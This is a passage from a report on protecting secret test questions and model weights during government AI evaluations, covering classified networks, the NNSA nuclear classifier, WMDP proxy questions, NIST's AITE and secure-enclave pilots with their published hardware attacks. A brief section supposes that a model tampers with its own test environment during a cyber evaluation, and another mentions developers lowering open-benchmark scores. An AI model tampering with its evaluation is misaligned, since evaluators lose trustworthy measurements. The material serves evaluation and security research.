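OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much a supplier can learn from one careless user. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked the model to edit status reports on covert operations against dissidents and foreign critics. From these prompts OpenAI learned that the effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. The user also asked for help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the model refused. About two weeks later the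 user submitted a report on what was clearly that campaign. The report included a hashtag that OpenAI found on several public websites. Another prompt described a website with an unusual phrase that matched the logo of a site OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence network in 2024.

This was ordinary use, not a test, and an evaluator would be unlikely to paste whole operational reports into a chatbot. OpenAI also could not confirm everything the user had written. But a test set has a weakness that ordinary use lacks, because evaluators choose and organise the questions around what their service needs to know.

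Intelligence agencies had this worry long before chatbots. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community, began a programme to develop ways of searching someone else's database without revealing the query to the database's owner. The owner would still be able to check that the search was permitted, and the searcher would receive only the matching records.

Encryption normally hides a question on its way to the supplier. But ProtoThema notes that foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it when they have the technology. A ten-year delay would remove most of the danger from a question about next week's operation, but a question about weapon design could be just as sensitive by then.

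An observer may be able to learn about a system from a field trial without breaking into anything. They can watch a drone fly from a satellite or ship, and pick up its signals with a radio receiver. From these they might estimate the drone's speed and range, or identify the frequencies that connect it to its operator, which an enemy could later try to jam. Crashes and abandoned flights show where the system has trouble. Testers can conceal some of this, for example by moving part of the trial into a simulator.

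### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define the conflict between a model's owner, M, and an outside evaluator, E. I_M is all the information the owner has, and I_E is the same for the evaluator. "Information" here includes facts, assurances, and access to things such as models and datasets.

Each side has a private set (P_M for the owner, P_E for the evaluator) of its own information that it wants to keep from the other. Each side also has a required set of information that it may demand from the other for the evaluation. The evaluator's required set, R_E, is therefore part of the owner's information, I_M, and the owner's required set, R_M, is part of the evaluator's information, I_E.

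There is a privacy problem if P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅. In words, the evaluator requires something that the owner wants to keep private. There is also a privacy problem if P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, which means that the owner requires something that the evaluator wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if both conditions hold. (The paper's explanation in words of the first formula actually describes the second, but the definitions make clear which is which.)

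For example, suppose a government weapons laboratory has written secret questions and wants to test a company's unreleased model. The four sets might look like this:

- P_M = {weights, training data}
- R_E = {weights, version number}
- P_E = {questions, answer key, network design}
- R_M = {questions, network design}

The laboratory asks for the weights because it doesn't want its questions to leave the building. The company asks to see the questions to check that the laboratory's staff use the model only for the agreed purpose. It also asks how the laboratory's network is built, to judge whether the weights would be safe there.

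The first overlap, P_M ∩ R_E, is {weights}, and the second, P_E ∩ R_M, is {questions, network design}. Neither is empty, so both sides face the problem.

The other items cause no conflict. The company can give each version an arbitrary number that reveals nothing about how the model works. The answer key is private, but the company doesn't need it. The training data is also private, but the laboratory hasn't asked for it. If the laboratory later wanted to check whether its questions had leaked into that data, it would have to add the data to R_E, which would enlarge the first overlap.

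To remove an overlap, one side has to drop a demand or give up some privacy. The laboratory could drop its demand for the weights and send its questions to the company's computers, which would empty the first overlap. But the model has to receive the questions to answer them, so they remain in R_M and the laboratory has to reveal them. Alternatively, the company could hand over the weights and stop asking to see the questions. It would then lose control of its main secret, and if the laboratory refused to describe its network, the company would have to trust the laboratory's assurance that the weights were safe.

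The formalism helps find where two parties' interests conflict, but it doesn't measure how likely a leak is or how much damage it would do. It also leaves out third parties, such as a spy who wants both the questions and the weights.

### Sending the questions or sending the weights

Outside evaluators commonly send their questions through the same online interface that the company's customers use. The company can instead send the weights to the government, which runs the model on its own computers. The table compares what happens to each secret in the laboratory example.

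| | Questions go to the company | Weights go to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and pattern of queries | The company can read them | They stay in the laboratory |
| The model's answers | The company can store them | They stay in the laboratory |
| Weights | They stay with the company | The laboratory holds a second copy |
| Version of the model | The laboratory relies on the company's word | The laboratory knows which file it tested, but not whether customers get the same one |

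An evaluator who tests through the company's interface bears most of the risk. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether such promises cover outside evaluations, or whether an evaluator could check that the company honours them. Even an honest company might make a mistake, and Trask and colleagues warn that contracts and no-logging systems could fail to stop private questions from slipping into later training.

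Evaluators accept these terms partly because they have little bargaining power. Where testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can refuse to be tested. A legal duty to submit to testing could reverse this imbalance, but Bucknall and colleagues caution that a badly designed one might significantly weaken the security of the models. A government that is also a large customer has more bargaining power than a private evaluator, though it may be reluctant to use that power against a company whose model it needs.

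If the weights go to the government, the company bears most of the commercial risk, which companies have been very reluctant to do. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received unprotected frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. They propose running the test inside a secure enclave, so that neither side has to show its secret to the other.

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an American court that it cannot see or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise its lack of control, because it was fighting the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk. If its description is accurate, the Pentagon can ask the models secret questions without Anthropic seeing them, because it runs the models itself.

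A laboratory that tests a model alone also loses the developer's help. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers on an audit by the organisation now called METR. When the researchers read the final report, they realised that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' approach. A laboratory that keeps its questions and methods secret may therefore underestimate the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving evaluators more information about the model instead, which would preserve the evaluators' independence but expose more of the developer's secrets.

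Neither arrangement removes an existing risk, because the original owner keeps a copy of whatever it sends. Suppose a spy has a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the company and, independently, a 5% chance of stealing them from the laboratory. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, nearly double the risk of keeping the weights only at the company. The increase is smaller if the laboratory's security is much better than the company's. The public also bears part of this risk, since a stolen model could help someone attack people who had no say in the arrangement.

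The danger grows when one government collects material from many companies. The Congressional Research Service warns that Executive Order 14409 could concentrate sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems, which could attract attackers. The order also creates a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities. A break-in at a shared government system could expose several developers' secrets at once, along with a list of unfixed software flaws. The Congressional Research Service reports no such theft. How serious the risk is depends on what the agencies store, how long they keep it, and whether they hold it all in one place.

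## Can classified facilities and substitute questions protect a test?

A government that wants to keep its test questions secret can bring the model into its own secure facility. It can also give the developer a version of the findings with secret details removed, ask substitute questions that aren't secret, or let a neutral body hold the data and run the test. These methods rely on guarded rooms, vetted staff and carefully chosen questions. None needs new technology, and all were in use by 2026.

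### Running the model on a classified network

A classified network is a group of computers that a government has approved for secret information and normally keeps separate from the public internet. To have a model tested there, the developer delivers either the weights or a sealed copy that government staff can query without seeing the weights. Cleared staff then enter questions and grade the answers on the same network.

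In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. An isolated network is particularly useful for testing versions without safeguards, which would be the most dangerous if they leaked. The classified cyber benchmark that agencies are developing under Executive Order 14409 will have to run on a similar network.

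The main benefit is that the supplier can't record the questions if the government runs the network. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic work that aimed to give evaluators the same guarantee on a supplier's own servers.

But a classified network doesn't always prevent the supplier from having access. IT-Online's *Pentagon signs OpenAI as Anthropic deadline passes* (2026) describes OpenAI's terms for providing models for classified use. OpenAI delivers the models through the cloud, keeps control of its "safety stack" (presumably the filters and monitoring around the model), and keeps employees with clearances "in the loop". The company says this helps it enforce its bans on uses such as mass domestic surveillance. A tester under these terms would need to know which OpenAI employees could read the test questions, and whether any record of the questions left the network.

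Isolation also slows updates. Someone has to bring in each new version, check it for malicious software and get permission to install it. The public version may change again in the meantime. For example, a government that had only the older copy of Mythos Preview would have missed the improvement that UK AISI found in the newer one.

A classified facility may make a model look weaker than it is. There may be too few AI chips to let the model work for as long as an attacker would let it, and the model can't search the web or download software. Few of the developer's engineers will have the clearance to come in and fix a bad set-up. One inexpensive check is to run the same non-secret benchmark inside the facility and on the developer's own servers. If the model does much worse inside, the testers should improve the set-up before they trust its results on secret questions.

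Clearances reduce the danger from staff but don't remove it. Anyone who runs the test can remember the questions, and an administrator may be able to copy the weights unless special hardware prevents it. A larger team has more expertise but also more people who could leak.

### Passing on a sanitised result

After the government tests a model in secret, the developer still has to find out what to fix. If officials report only that the model failed, the developer can do little, but if they show the developer the answers that worried them and confirm which parts were right, they reveal the secret. They can instead pass on a sanitised result, which is a finding with the secret details removed.

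The main public example is a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The partnership began in April 2024, and Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made its tests public that November. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) adds that the partners were also looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

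NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, according to Anthropic. They then drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

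Checking the classifier raised the same privacy problem, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated many more like them. It ran these artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the partners repeated the process.

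The published test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% correctly overall.

These figures let us estimate how many of the prompts were harmless. Every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, so the overall error rate (3.8%) equals the miss rate (5.2%) multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful. That share is therefore about 73%. In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 would have been harmless.

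The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. Even a much lower rate would be a problem, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are worrying. The classifier would catch about 95 of these. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

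The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic used it to monitor a portion of Claude's traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. Another Anthropic system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from members of Anthropic's red team who didn't know it was running. This is some evidence that it works on prompts from outside the original test, but Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate for real traffic.

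A gap in the indicators would be hard to find because the NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples behind the test prompts. If it had left out one route to a weapon, by oversight or because the route was too secret to mention, that route could be missing from both. The classifier could then score well in the test and still miss real conversations about that route. Anthropic couldn't discover this by itself, but the NNSA could try secret prompts on a copy of the classifier in its own facility and tell Anthropic only how many the classifier missed.

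The list of indicators may also be sensitive, since it shows readers which subjects worry the NNSA. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. This would protect more models, but the indicators could then leak from any company that received them.

Testing by voluntary agreement can also stop because of an unrelated dispute between the two sides. In early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026) noted in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was among the company's partners.

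### Asking substitute questions

Most researchers have no access to classified facilities, so they need substitute questions they can share. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) made public the best-known collection, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The first version contained 4,157 multiple-choice questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues published a version later that year with 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

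The researchers began by describing how someone might carry out each kind of attack. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know, but avoided the most dangerous knowledge. Some questions cover precursors, meaning published research that someone would have to understand before attempting something worse. Others cover knowledge that is almost too sensitive to publish. A cyberweapon needs a way to spread, a trigger and a payload, so a cybersecurity question can test whether a model understands one of these without asking it to describe a whole weapon.

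At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the researchers removed these immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged whether each question in those subjects was sensitive. The researchers also checked the benchmark against American export controls, with advice from outside lawyers.

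This filtering makes the benchmark safe to publish, but it removes the questions that would best show whether a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues tested how much this mattered using 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to release. They gave these and the open biology questions to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, two models whose weights anyone can download. Each model was about as accurate on the private questions as on the open ones.

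The researchers then used unlearning, which is extra training to make a model lose particular knowledge. On the open biology questions, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Both models' accuracy on the private questions fell to similar levels.

This is a sensible way to check a proxy, and the result is encouraging. However, with 122 questions, the margin of error around a score of 65.5% is about 8 points, and two models are too few to show that the relationship holds generally. The private questions were also multiple-choice and came from the same project as the open ones, whereas a government's secrets may be much less like the open benchmark.

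A model can do well on proxy questions because it has memorised the answers. Li and colleagues took many of the biology questions from open-access papers, which were probably in the models' training data. A model that recalls a published fact may be no help with a problem whose solution is classified. Even a model that knows all the relevant facts may be unable to combine them into a working plan, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge probably can't help an attacker much.

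A low score can still mislead if the developer used unlearning to produce it. Li and colleagues further trained a model on cybersecurity text after it had undergone unlearning, and it recovered its performance on the cybersecurity questions. Anyone who obtained the weights could retrain the model in the same way.

Testers should also describe proxy scores carefully. In its draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST asks evaluators to specify both the capability they want to assess and how they will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). WMDP measures knowledge of subjects related to weapons. A tester would need further evidence that its score correlates with the ability to make weapons before calling it a measure of that ability.

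Open benchmarks go out of date, too. In 2024 GPT-4 already scored 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions, which left little room to distinguish the stronger models that followed. Public questions can also end up in models' training data. Scale AI, whose staff helped create WMDP, withheld DualChem to avoid this contamination.

### Calibrating open questions with secret ones

A government could make open questions more useful by measuring how well they predict performance on secret ones. It would test several models on both sets inside a classified facility and fit a line to the pairs of scores. It could then test a new model on the open questions alone and estimate its score on the secret ones.

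Suppose six models score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a large open set. On 50 secret questions, the same models score 32%, 36%, 52%, 62%, 66% and 82%. The line that best fits these invented results is:

secret score = open score − 10 points

A seventh model that scores 75% on the open questions should therefore score about 65% on the secret ones. With so few models, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 54% to 76%. The prediction would help officials decide which models to test on the secret questions first, but the interval is too wide to show that a model is safe.

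The interval covers only how the seventh model would do on those same 50 questions, which may not represent the whole secret subject. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and that testers have to calculate the two differently. Adding thousands of open questions would not solve this problem, because the secret set would still contain only 50.

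The relationship may also change. A line that fits six older models may not fit a stronger one, or one trained on different data, so testers would have to keep running the secret set on some new models. If a model scored 75% on the open questions and 90% on the secret ones, the open test would have missed a dangerous ability. A model whose secret score fell far below the line might have memorised the open questions.

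Li and colleagues suggest that a WMDP score above some threshold could lead to a fuller evaluation, such as red teaming by biosecurity experts. This would save scarce experts' time, but it would give developers a reason to lower their models' scores on the open questions without making the models any safer. To discourage this, a government could pick some low-scoring models at random and give them the secret test.

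### Keeping the data permanently withheld

The owner of a test can also withhold the questions permanently and show developers only their scores. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST acts as a neutral third party between data providers and model providers (NIST, 2026). The data providers supply datasets that nobody else can get, each with a task to perform, and the model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a "sequestered" environment, which keeps the data away from the developers.

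A hospital, for example, could learn how leading models perform on its records without sending those records to the companies. The companies could compare their models on data that none of them had trained on. Bucknall and colleagues had proposed a neutral intermediary as one way to keep each side's material private from the other. They cautioned that developers might have to give up some control over the evaluation, and that both sides would need to trust the intermediary.

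According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects AITE's data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive but unclassified material. AITE is therefore not suitable for classified questions about weapons. Its first three tasks have little to do with weapons. Models interpret images from quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons), help to check data on human genetic variation, and look for public safety emergencies in pictures. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials for the first task, 10,000 for the second and 3,000 for the third.

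The programme started with results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, and wants it to be secure enough for controlled but unclassified operational data. NIST has already run tests on sensitive government records. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* describes NIST's evaluation of software that estimates age from faces, which uses about 11 million photographs from sources such as visas, border crossings and arrests. The results show how each product's errors vary with age and region of origin. NIST can therefore keep test data private and still tell the public a good deal about how a system fails.

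Withheld data can lose its value even if nobody steals it, because a developer can keep submitting models until one gets a good score. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 67%, to a test with 600 questions. The standard error of each score is about 1.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 3.6 points too high on average. With 50 questions, it will be about 12 points too high. Testers can limit how often a developer may submit, or keep a second set of questions for the final result.

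Outsiders can't check withheld questions for mistakes, so a wrong answer key could go unnoticed for years. Data providers can check their own questions, but a company that supplied a dataset and also entered a model would have an advantage. The tester would have to bar such entries or at least disclose them.

NIST warns readers not to expect a model to do as well on new data and tasks as it does on AITE's. It hopes some broader conclusions will be possible once the programme has many more datasets. Until then, an agency with a secret task could use the public results to choose which models to try, but it would still have to test them on that task inside its own facility.

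## Can secure hardware and cryptography keep both sides' secrets?

Someone inside a classified facility can usually copy the test questions or the model weights, however well the government guards it. Engineers hope to prevent this with a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The evaluator sends in the questions, the developer sends in the weights, and only the agreed result leaves the enclave.

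In theory, homomorphic encryption could do this without special chips. It allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a company could run its model on questions it can't read. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes the technique as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. Some computer therefore has to hold both the questions and the weights in readable form. An enclave confines them to a small part of that computer that is hard to look into.

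### How an enclave works

An enclave's security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secrets leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign the certificates, a valid signature no longer proves that a message came from a genuine chip.

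Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An operator who copies the memory or removes the disk should get only encrypted data.

AI models do most of their calculations on a graphics processor (GPU), which is separate from the computer's main processor. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can extend the protected area to cover both chips, which then encrypt the data they send each other.

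Encrypted memory doesn't protect secrets if the software inside the enclave leaks them. A program could send the questions to the developer, or an administrator could log in and change the software. The software's builders therefore disable the screen, keyboard and remote login, and restrict what the programs can send out. The evaluator then needs proof that the enclave is running only this software.

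The proof relies on hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates the hash of the next layer before handing over control. This is called measurement. The machine can combine the measurements into one value, updating it at each layer:

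new value = H(old value followed by H(next layer))

Here H is the hash function. Because each value depends on all the earlier ones, a change to any layer changes the final value.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. To find that out, the evaluator needs the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the program in the enclave. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can compile the code and compare the hashes, or rely on others who have. Trask and colleagues explain that one honest person who publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

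The chip then produces an attestation, a signed report that shows which software the enclave is running. The evaluator and the developer each check the signature and compare the measurements with the values they expect. They also check that the report contains a random number they just sent, because otherwise someone could reuse an old report. The report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started, which each side uses to set up an encrypted connection. They send their secrets only if every check succeeds.

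### Protecting two parties from each other

An enclave normally protects a customer's data from the company that runs the computer. In a double-blind evaluation, it must also hide the evaluator's questions from the developer and the developer's model weights from the evaluator.

Keeping both sides' secrets is fairly easy if both can read all the software. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could inspect a short program that takes in both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. Once they had confirmed that an enclave was running this program, each could safely enter their balance.

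In a test of an AI model, however, the code may be as secret as the data. The developer's code reveals the model's architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the test works. If the evaluator can't read the developer's code, that code could copy the test questions somewhere else without the evaluator noticing.

Trask and colleagues propose limiting what hidden code can do. Even a secret model design is built from ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, that public software libraries provide. Each side can hide the order in which its code uses these operations, while the enclave confirms that the hidden code calls only functions on an agreed list. None of the listed functions can send data out, so hidden code could combine the questions and the weights in any way its author liked, but it couldn't open a network connection.

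PySyft, a free program from the nonprofit OpenMined, organises the procedure:

1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both sides check the enclave's attestation.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write and try out code without seeing the real ones.
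4. Each side uploads its secrets and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
5. Each side reads the visible code, checks that the hidden parts call only allowed functions, and approves the run.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

OpenMined first tried this kind of procedure with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither organisation put real secrets at risk. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced UK AISI's confidential questions. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

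Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time working out and approving what the enclave should do.

The code was less private than the data. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the researcher could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could see UK AISI's evaluation code. They conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. That conclusion was premature, because the only test of a language model had used a public model and five public questions. Beers and Toner work at a Georgetown University centre that was one of OpenMined's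 early funders.

The 2026 pilot did involve real secrets. AVERI, an independent research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

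For the AVERI test, the enclave used an Intel processor and one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses to them, and that neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

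Trask and colleagues' paper on the pilot is about the method and gives no scores. It is frank about three weaknesses in the set-up:

- **Unchecked code.** Google could not rewrite the model's code to use only public functions without a major engineering effort. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of it or confirm that it kept to an allowed list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
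- **Builds that outsiders can't reproduce.** The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but Google's private signing keys go into each build. Nobody else can produce an identical copy.
- **Google's part in the attestation.** The evaluators relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report.

These weaknesses matter because Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. The encrypted memory made it much harder for Google's staff to read the prompts, but the evaluators had to trust Google at several points where the full scheme would have let them check for themselves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's own announcement, makes the stronger claim that the method eliminates the old compromise between exposing the prompts and exposing the weights. The method did reduce the exposure of both, which no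 earlier test of a company's secret model had done.

### What enclaves cost in speed

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, and did not measure it themselves.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) give more detailed measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in the technology, but they tested it carefully, running the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard software not adjusted for enclaves, the loss could reach 30% to 40%.

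Most of that larger loss is avoidable. The main processor sends the GPU a stream of small commands, and encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second to each. In one experiment, a step that needed about 181 commands took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When the software bundled the commands, the step took only 4% longer.

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into UK AISI's Zero Energy network. If the model was calculating the whole time, an enclave with a 3% loss would add about half an hour, which would hardly matter to a tester. A 40% loss would add about 10 hours, so a test with a fixed time limit could make the model look weaker than it is. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

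### What neither pilot showed

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and it ran on a single GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, often spread over several machines. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that eight GPUs in one machine would work well, but they did not measure connections between machines. The report on the 2024 pilot also warns that in large groups of GPUs, the timing of the messages between them could reveal something about the model's design.

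Both pilots also tested a model that only answers prompts. An agent that breaks into networks needs tools and a target, whereas an enclave is safest with as little outside contact as possible. Evaluators could put a whole simulated network inside the enclave, but they would then have to measure and approve far more software, some of it commercial and without public source code.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might nonetheless suit tests of advanced cyber abilities. If a model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. This would work only if the enclave kept measuring its software during the test, because a hash taken at start-up wouldn't reflect later changes.

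Neither pilot used classified data, and nothing in them shows that a government's security officials would accept an enclave's hardware protection as a substitute for cleared staff and a guarded building. Officials would have to accept this before the government put secret weapons questions into an enclave on a company's cloud.

An enclave also doesn't prove that the developer submitted the model it sells. Beers and Toner say OpenMined might later add a check against swapping models. In OpenMined's early deployments, the model's owner could reject any question, so Beers and Toner suggest laws requiring companies to cooperate with important research.

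The US government has begun to study the method. In March 2026 CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for the confidentiality, but the only applications it names are measurements such as AI's effect on workers' productivity. The partners plan to use PySyft, and the results will inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't commit CAISI to testing any particular model this way.

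### How an enclave can fail

Nobody outside the manufacturer can fully check an enclave, because the lowest layers of software in the main processor are secret. Users therefore have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since the same company already vouches for the chip. They also say that every customer gets the same low-level software, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to use it against one victim. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPU enclaves, found that the company's lack of transparency makes it hard to tell whether they meet the requirements or could withstand various attacks.

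An operator who can't read an enclave's memory may still learn a lot by watching how the enclave uses it. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on Intel TDX, the processor technology in the 2026 pilot. The prompts, which in a secret test are the secret questions, stayed encrypted, but the researchers recovered their words from the places in memory that the model's software consulted while processing them. A single recording was enough to recover a prompt reliably, according to a summary of the paper from CISPA, a German research centre.

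Intel argued in a security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the enclave can prevent such attacks if it is written to follow Intel's guidance. That may be true, but in a double-blind test the software that processes the prompts normally belongs to the developer, and the evaluator may not be able to read it. The evaluator would then depend on the developer to protect the questions from the developer's own cloud staff.

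Someone with physical access to the server can do more. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the keys behind Intel's attestation. They then passed NVIDIA's checks while running programs with no enclave protection. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used $159 of parts to build a device that lets an attacker who controls the server's ordinary software forge an Intel attestation after one brief visit to the machine. If the report is forged, an evaluator could make every check correctly and still send the questions to a machine that exposes them.

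Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not designed to resist DDRop, because it requires physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that a simple software update cannot fix the weakness. This is a serious gap for weapons tests, since a spy who wanted the test questions might well bribe a technician for physical access.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describes two that researchers published in November 2026 against AMD SEV-SNP, the processor technology used in the 2024 pilot. Both let someone who controls the server's software read an enclave's data, and one can also fake the attestation. AMD had issued some fixes in August and planned to send others to server makers in November and December. An attestation includes the version of the low-level software,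 so evaluators can refuse a machine that lacks the latest fixes, but this doesn't protect them against flaws that nobody has reported.

The connection to an enclave may also be vulnerable. An attestation shows which software is running but not where. In July 2026 researchers reported that a user could check a genuine enclave and still send data to a compromised machine. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. PySyft's enclaves also put a key in the attestation to secure the connection, so evaluators should find out whether the same attack works there.

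Researchers carried out these attacks on their own equipment, not on either pilot. Their results still show that it matters who runs the machine, because most of the attacks require control of the server or entry to the building, which the cloud company has. If that company also owns the model, the enclave has to protect the evaluator's questions from the party best placed to attack it. If the evaluator runs the machine instead, the enclave has to protect the model's weights from the evaluator.

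The two sides could put the machine in a guarded data centre that neither controls alone. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that users accept only specific chips they know are in secure places. The enclave would protect the secrets from most of the data centre's staff, and guards would protect it from physical attack. This would cost more than renting a machine in a commercial cloud, but far fewer people would be able to steal anything.

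According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends enclaves for the two highest levels of its security scale for model weights, and requires those enclaves to have protection against physical attacks. The chip makers exclude such attacks, so that protection has to come from somewhere else.

### What the results give away

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, and the result contains information about the secrets. A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit. A score on 600 questions can take 601 values, so it reveals up to log₂(601), or about 9.2 bits. A list of which questions the model got right can reveal up to 600 bits.

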